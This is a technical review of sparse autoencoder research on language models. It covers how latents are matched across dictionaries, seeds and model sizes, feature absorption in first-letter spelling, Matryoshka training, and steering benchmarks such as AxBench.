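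Latents that fire together don't always affect the output in the same way. The two models' latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on next-token scores had a correlation of only 0.23. For another pair, the activation correlation was 0.98 and the correlation between effects was negative. Both of these latents fire on "pone", from the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and both strongly predict the full stop that follows. Their effects differ on tokens that would be implausible there. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each activation by its effect on the token that came next, the resulting correlations agreed closely with plain activation correlations.

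Activations can also be used to match latents between models of different sizes or architectures. A latent's direction has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M, so the two can't be compared directly. *Towards Universality* (2024) matches latents between a Pythia transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, by their highest correlation over one million tokens. Mamba's 24 SAEs have about 590,000 latents in total, and searching that many can produce high correlations by chance, so the matches should be compared with a demanding baseline. For example, if every latent fired on only two tokens, the best match would usually have a correlation of 0.5 by chance.

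*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether matched latents have the same relationships with one another in different models. The paper pairs latents by activation correlation, measures the distance between every two decoder directions within each model, and then correlates the two sets of distances. If the relationships are the same, a "rage" latent that is close to "fury" and far from "Tuesday" in one model should also be in the other. The paper reports high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

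Lan and colleagues computed their scores on a filtered set of latents. They kept a pair only if the two latents shared a word among the tokens that activated them most, and in the main results they removed latents that had matched more than one partner. Their simplest baseline pairs latents at random, which is easy to beat if words with related meanings have related directions in every model. A stricter test took only latents for one topic, such as emotions, and shuffled the pairs within it, so scoring well against this baseline requires the right partners as well as the right topic.

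### Same data, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used weights to match latents across dictionaries for the same model. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

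Only 42 percent of latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30 percent were shared. Most latents had the same partner whether partners were chosen by best match or by assignment, so the choice of rule made little difference.

With nine seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. If every latent had the same 58 percent chance of having no counterpart in each comparison, only about 1 percent would have none in all eight. Some latents are therefore much more likely than others to reappear across seeds. The unshared latents are not all noise, since one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and its description predicted its activations well.

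Earlier studies, including Leask and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries, found that more than 90 percent of latents had counterparts. Paulo and Belrose point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used an L1 penalty. In their tests, L1 SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and overlap fell as width or $k$ increased and rose with longer training. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues matched was also small and used an L1 penalty, so its higher agreement doesn't contradict the later result.

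A latent with no match by weights can still have one by activations. Suppose two latents have encoder directions $u + n_1$ and $u + n_2$, where $u$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between the encoders is only 0.5, but the latents fire identically if the model's activations never vary along $n_1$ or $n_2$. Conversely, two latents with similar encoder directions but different biases may fire on different tokens. The descriptions that Paulo and Belrose generated suggest that most unshared latents really do differ from their assigned partners. An unshared latent could still have a better partner by activation elsewhere in the dictionary, and running the nine SAEs on the same text would show how often this happens.

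Researchers have also matched latents between layers by their weights, which requires no text. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues use cosine similarity to trace latents that persist, change or first appear in successive layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* aligns Gemma 2 dictionaries by minimising the squared difference between their weights, after adjusting the weights for each latent's activation threshold. Paulo and Belrose warn that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed, which probably made the Gemma 2 latents easier to match. Matching by activations wouldn't remove this advantage, because a shared starting point can make the SAEs learn similar latents.

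| Study | Dictionaries compared | Matched by | Choice of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | two one-layer models | activations | best match |
| Balcells and colleagues | adjacent layers of GPT-2 | activations | every pair above a threshold |
| *Towards Universality* | Pythia and Mamba | activations | best match |
| Lan and colleagues | pairs of models | activations, then decoder geometry | best match, then filters |
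| Paulo and Belrose | different seeds | weights | one-to-one |
| *Mechanistic Permutability* | layers of Gemma 2 | weights | one-to-one |
| Laptev and colleagues | consecutive layers | weights | best match |

Decoder cosine similarity is a poor way to find which latents affect one another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied triples of latents in Pythia-160M, with one before layer 8, one in the output of that layer's MLP, and one after the layer. They ablated the MLP latent and called the effect strong if the last latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88 percent of the 38,125 strong cases, neither of the first two latents had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the last. The figure was 54 percent in a selected subset for Gemma 3 4B.

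This is stronger evidence against using weights to find a latent's causes than against using them to find its copies, since a latent for the Baltic region could help activate one for Estonia without being its counterpart. High similarity still predicted strong effects, which occurred in 70 percent of the triples where the MLP latent closely resembled the last latent, compared with 14.5 percent of all triples.

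### False matches and split latents

A few unusual tokens can cause errors in activation matching. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire independently at a strength of 2 on 1 percent of ordinary tokens. Both also fire at a strength of 50 on the first token of each text, and one token in a thousand is a first token. Their Pearson correlation is 0.98, almost entirely because of the first tokens. If activations are recorded only as on or off, the correlation falls to 0.09.

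Shuffling the activations can't reveal this error, because the two latents do fire together on the opening token. Lan and colleagues found that pairs whose strongest tokens were padding, line breaks or punctuation greatly lowered their geometric scores, so they removed those pairs. A broader check is to leave out the most common shared tokens and see whether the latents still match. Two latents that both respond to "how" might respond to different uses of the word, so it also helps to compare them only on tokens where at least one fires.

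Feature splitting causes a different problem, because a broad latent has no single correct match. In the weekday example, "all seven days" corresponds to B's two day latents together, since their activations sum exactly to its own.

Bricken and colleagues traced latents from narrow dictionaries to wider ones using a similarity measure that can stay high when a latent splits. They computed the cosine similarity between two latents' activations only on tokens where the first fires, then only where the second fires, and kept the higher value. For the "all seven days" and "Saturday and Sunday" latents, the two values are 0.53 and 1, so the pair scores 1. They linked latents that scored above about 0.4. Latents merged as well as split from one width to the next, so the resulting structure was not a tree. Like the overlap coefficient, this measure can give a high score to a dense latent paired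 with an unrelated one.

### Agreement on one concept

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares whole sets of latents across SAEs of different types, widths and sparsities for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It uses optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Unlike one-to-one assignment, optimal transport can divide a latent's weight among several latents in the other SAE, so it can handle dictionaries of different sizes.

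The SAEs' decoder directions aligned weakly, and their activations on random training text were slightly more consistent but showed no clear alignment. The SAEs aligned strongly when the researchers used only examples of a single concept, such as temperature. The researchers conclude that the SAEs share the geometry of a concept even though they divide the concept among different latents.

Individual latents can differ between two dictionaries even when the groups they belong to carry the same information. Suppose a model represents a concept in three dimensions. Dictionary A covers the space with six latents, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes. Dictionary B does the same with axes rotated so that no B direction has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any A direction. If the data are normally distributed and spread evenly in all directions, the activations of the closest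 pairs have a correlation of about 0.60. At a threshold of 0.7, no latent has a match by either cosine similarity or activation correlation. Yet both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, and B's six activations can be calculated from A's.

The strong alignment on single concepts also has simpler explanations. As the study notes, SAEs that accurately reconstruct the same activations must preserve their geometry. Narrow data also make matching easier. The temperature examples are 150 sentences that differ only in the number of degrees. If one latent's activation rises in proportion to temperature and another's rises with its square, starting from zero, their correlation is 0.97, even if one responds to heat and the other to large numbers. The study reports no comparison with random dictionaries on the same sentences. Another control would be to match latents on one sentence pattern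 and test the matches on a different one.

A group's activation strengths may also be more stable than which of its latents fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* measured the similarity of texts by the overlap between their sets of active latents, and this measure agreed less with human judgments of concepts than cosine similarity did. A co-activation graph that records only whether latents fire could therefore miss some of what two dictionaries have in common.

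Retraining with different seeds can still help distinguish the two readings of a co-activation cluster. If an SAE has divided a smooth, multidimensional feature, the data may not favor any one set of directions, so a new seed could divide it differently. If the model adds distinct parts that also occur separately in text, such as a weekday and a missing space, new SAEs should tend to learn the same parts. A cluster whose members reappear individually across seeds is therefore better evidence of composition than one in which only the overall space reappears. It isn't proof, because the sparsity penalty can favor the same composed or absorbed latents in every run. A good first test would be to train several SAEs on layer 0 of GPT-2, where the weekday cluster was found, with different seeds and check whether each learns a separate latent for weekdays without a leading space.

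## First-letter spelling: one concept spread over many latents

Two dictionaries can divide the same concept differently, and a single dictionary can spread one concept over latents that never fire together. First-letter spelling is the best-measured case because a token's first letter is unambiguous. *A is for Absorption* (2024, revised November 2025) measured how completely the latents for a letter cover the words that start with it. These latents usually fail to fire on some of those words, where a latent for the specific word often encodes the first letter instead.

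### The task, the probe and the main latents

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that paired words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and ended with a new word for the model to complete, such as "dog". They recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the tokens and tested it on the rest. The probes show whether a direction in the activations represents the letter. If a probe detects the S in a word but the SAE's S latent does not activate, the gap comes from the SAE, not the model.

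For each letter, the researchers then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, these candidates never matched the probes' average F1. They were precise at a low L0 but missed many words, and raising L0 reduced the misses but added false positives. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

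Ordinary feature splitting explains some of the misses. One layer 0 SAE has one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for a capital "L". To find such splits, the researchers trained classifiers on the best latent, then the best two, and so on up to 15. They counted each added latent as another of the letter's main latents if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01.

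### What fires on "short"

Other misses don't follow this pattern. In a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

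To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25, then estimated how far this difference would fall without each latent. The effect of latent 1085 was above 6, and no other latent reached 0.5. When they removed the part of latent 1085 along the probe direction and repeated the test, its effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the S from that part of the latent, not from anything else the latent encodes about "short".

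This is unusually direct evidence that an SAE has divided a concept, because the later layers respond to the same S direction whichever latent supplies it. Latent 1085 is also a composed latent, since it represents both the word and its first letter. A researcher who saw only that the two latents never fire together could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't combine the word with its spelling.

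### How often absorption happens

To turn the "short" case into a rate, the researchers collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of a letter's main latents were silent. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect met two conditions: a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is

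$$\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The similarity condition is weak, so the selection depends mostly on the ablation condition. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and about 12 percent of random directions in that space would pass the similarity condition, or roughly 1,900 latents in a dictionary of 16,384.

Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate rose with width and fell as L0 increased. *SAEBench* found the same two trends in its own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that absorption also rises with SAE capacity in Qwen-2.5-3B. The trend with width suggests that a bigger dictionary won't necessarily separate concepts more cleanly.

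The amount of absorption varies widely. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *AbsTopK* reports lower scores at the same layer. The table converts its results so that a higher number means more absorption.

| Model and layer | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
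|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Scores differ much less between the three types of SAE than between the models, so allowing latents to go negative doesn't solve the problem. The Pythia scores deserve less weight, because *SAEBench* warns that small models may represent spelling too weakly for the test to work well.

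The original rate is also deliberately conservative. It ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly, and words on which several latents share the letter. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, and changing the original token no longer has much effect. An appendix to *A is for Absorption* suggests replacing the ablation with each latent's share of the probe direction,

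$$\frac{z_l\,(d_l \cdot p)}{x \cdot p},$$

where $z_l$ is the latent's activation, $d_l$ its decoder direction, $p$ the probe direction and $x$ the model's activation. If the main latent supplies 30 percent of the S direction and a word latent supplies 60 percent, this version detects partial absorption that the original misses. *SAEBench* also extends the metric to partial absorption and to several absorbing latents, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original rates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a fractional score of this kind to families of concepts as well as letters. That is a useful step, since spelling may not be typical of what a model represents.

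### What Matryoshka training changes

Bussmann and colleagues reduced the rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same width and L0 by changing the training objective. Their Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, here the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. (The full loss also has a small auxiliary term.)

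The dog and labrador features from the toy models show why this works. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent. On a labrador token, the dictionary's squared error is 1 if the dog latent fires and 2 if it does not. Absorption therefore adds 1 to this error on every labrador token, but reduces an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ by only about 0.12.

The Matryoshka SAE also needed one main latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer. *SAEBench* likewise found that absorption got only slightly worse as Matryoshka SAEs widened. However, at an L0 above 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage over other types on the paper's benchmarks.

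The drop of 0.44 is hard to attribute to noise. When Chanin (2026) repeated the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* on one Gemma Scope SAE, a difference of 0.09 was enough to stand out from random variation on every metric in the main results. Those metrics did not include absorption, however. The paper audited six of the *SAEBench* metrics and found that two should not be used to evaluate SAEs. Both had favoured Matryoshka SAEs in the earlier comparisons, and both could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin, who is also a lead author of *A is for Absorption*, left out the absorption metric because that metric diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality. A similar audit of absorption should be possible, because Chanin's synthetic data include nested features with known directions.

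Matryoshka training creates a new problem for co-activation research. In an ordinary SAE, absorption stops a parent latent from firing with its child, so co-activation statistics miss the link between them. A Matryoshka SAE keeps the parent active, so a co-activation graph could show a letter's latent as a hub connected to latents for words that start with that letter. But the training objective rewards general latents that stay active alongside specific ones, so this pattern wouldn't by itself show that the model organizes words this way. In a toy model with a known tree of features, the Matryoshka SAE did recover the features with only small errors. However, its inner dictionaries are narrow, and Dorrell's analysis suggests that a narrow dictionary mixes some labrador content into its dog latent. Matryoshka training may therefore replace some absorption with this kind of mixing.

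### Recall of one latent and of a set

Absorption matters most to an auditor who needs to find every case of something; *A is for Absorption* gives bias and deceptive behaviour as examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept is present on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. Its main latent fires on 850 of them, and three other latents cover 120 of the remaining 150. Each latent also fires on some tokens without the concept.

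| Latents used | Concept tokens found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 850 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| + latent A | 910 | 60 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| + latent B | 950 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| + latent C | 970 | 300 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Latents A and B are clearly worth adding. Latent C detects 20 more tokens but adds 200 false alarms, so the set's F1 falls below that of the main latent alone. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour might accept the extra false alarms, but someone filtering text automatically probably wouldn't. A classifier that gives each latent a weight and a threshold could do better than a rule that counts any firing as a detection.

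The "short" latent would add almost no false alarms to a search for words that start with S, since every variant of "short" starts with S. But it covers only one word. If hundreds of words have their own absorbing latents, the auditor needs hundreds of latents to cover them.

The auditor also has to notice the gap. People usually interpret a latent by reading the text that activates it most, which can't show where the latent failed to fire. The researchers found the gap on "short" because they had labels and a probe. But an auditor with enough labels to train a probe could use it instead of the latents, and the probe was more accurate than the letter latents in any of the SAEs. SAEs are most attractive for concepts that nobody has labelled, and absorbed cases are easiest to overlook for those concepts.

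### Why a co-activation graph misses the set

An absorbing latent fires only where the main latent does not, so the two share no tokens, their Jaccard score is zero, and no positive edge joins them. In the invented example, zero overlap would be only weak evidence of exclusion, because we would expect the main latent and latent A to share just 0.63 tokens by chance.

More text would show that the exclusion is real but not that it reflects absorption, because the latent for "starts with S" also excludes latents for "dog", "table" and every other word with a different first letter. Signed couplings, like those in the Llama study, can represent exclusion, but separating absorbed words from unrelated ones requires other information.

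One option is to look only at tokens where the concept is present. The main latent fires on 85 percent of the 1,000 concept tokens. If latent A's 60 firings there were unrelated to the main latent's, we would expect 51 shared tokens, so an overlap of zero is far below chance. A latent for "dog" wouldn't fire on these tokens at all. Selecting the tokens requires labels or a probe.

A second dictionary can replace labels. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in the dictionary with 1,000 latents did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. These two name latents never co-activated with the general latent in their own dictionary, but they did co-activate with the general latent in the smaller one.

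The overlap coefficient and PMI suit this comparison better than Jaccard, which gives nested pairs low scores. If a narrow dictionary had a latent that fired on exactly the 1,000 concept tokens in the invented example, its overlap coefficient with latent A would be 0.86 and its PMI 6.4, but its Jaccard score would be only 0.06.

The weights offer another clue. In the fully absorbed version of the dog example, the dog latent has decoder direction $p$ and encoder direction $p - c$, while the labrador latent's decoder points along $p + c$. The decoders overlap, since $p \cdot (p + c) = 1$, but the dog latent's encoder gives no response to the labrador direction:

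$$(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 0.$$

Both products would be positive for two near-duplicate latents and near zero for two unrelated ones. *A is for Absorption* suggests using this mismatch between encoder and decoder as a detector, but notes that it can have other causes. The signal may also be faint in practice, since latent 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe even though it supplied all of the first-letter information.

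Partial absorption is easier to find because the main latent still fires. In toy experiments, it occurred when the general feature varied in strength, and also when the specific feature occasionally appeared without the general one. On-off counts would show a strong link between the main latent and the specific one, unless a minimum activation, such as the 1.5 that Clarke and colleagues used, removed the main latent's weak firings. If activation strengths are available, a main latent that weakens whenever one of the specific latents fires is worth inspecting more closely.

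### Steering with one latent

The same gaps affect steering. To change the model's answer, the letter study set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for a random new letter to its usual strength. This worked fairly well on average in layers 7 to 9, and better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the failures. On "short", the main S latent is already at zero, so setting it to zero does nothing, and the "short" latent keeps supplying the S.

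*AxBench* (2025) compared SAE steering with simpler methods on a broader task. The model has to follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a given concept, such as baseball. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the rating 0, as when steering is so strong that it destroys the grammar.

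Its title gives the main result: *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. Prompting, which simply tells the model to include the concept, did best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels for the latents. They replaced the automatic labels with ones based on human tags:

1. Run posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B, and record the share of each post's tokens on which each latent fires.
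2. Measure how well each latent predicts each tag that users gave the posts, such as "baseball".
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and latents that score poorly on a quick test of their effect on the output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.
5. Steer with each latent at 20 strengths, and choose the best strength for each one separately, with different instructions for choosing and scoring.

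On several forums, the chosen latents came close to the *AxBench* results for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They scored below prompting on the overall rating, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. The latents evidently pushed the model towards their labelled topics but made the rest of the answer somewhat worse. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for checking labels than for products.

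Their results support the claim that selection matters. When they kept the original Neuronpedia labels, the latents their method chose still steered better than random ones, so clearer labels can't account for the whole improvement. Choosing latents by their effect on the output helped only modestly, and neither low nor high L0 had a clear advantage.

The comparison with LoRA is less secure because the LoRA score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts, whereas the new SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, probably because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The method also keeps only the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. This shows that some latents steer well, but a user who starts with a particular concept may not find a good latent for it.

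### Steering with a set

Treating one latent as the whole concept is a separate weakness, and it matters more for removing a concept than for adding one. *SAEBench* points out that steering a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when many latents represent the concept, but setting latents to zero removes the concept completely only if all of them are included. For example, raising the main latent for the letter S may be enough to make the model answer "S", but removing the first-letter concept from every word that starts with S also requires setting the absorbing latents to zero.

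Adding those latents to the set can backfire when the goal is to increase a concept. Raising the "short" latent would add the meaning of "short" along with the S, and setting it to zero would remove both. A more precise intervention would change only the part of each latent that lies along the letter's direction, but it would rely mostly on the probe, and the SAE would add little.

Several *SAEBench* tests change sets of latents. One of them, RAVEL, learns which latents to copy from one city to another so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. On a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an average of 0.68 for making the intended change and 0.71 for a combined score that also counts leaving other facts unchanged. Sets of latents can therefore change one fact fairly selectively, though far from perfectly.

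Another test trains a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are confounded, then removes the latents most associated with gender. The score on the same SAE rose from 0.17 with 10 latents removed to 0.35 with 500, which weakly supports the idea that one concept is spread over hundreds of latents. The support is weak because this is one of the two metrics that failed Chanin's audit, and with large sets of latents, better synthetic SAEs scored lower.

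The clearest gain from using a set of latents is still in swapping countries in Gemma 2, where sets succeeded more often than single latents but also acted in many more layers. A fair test would use the *AxBench* instructions to compare the best single latent, a set chosen to cover the words that latent misses, and a set of unrelated latents with the same total strength. It should score adding and removing the concept separately, because a set that improves removal could make addition worse.
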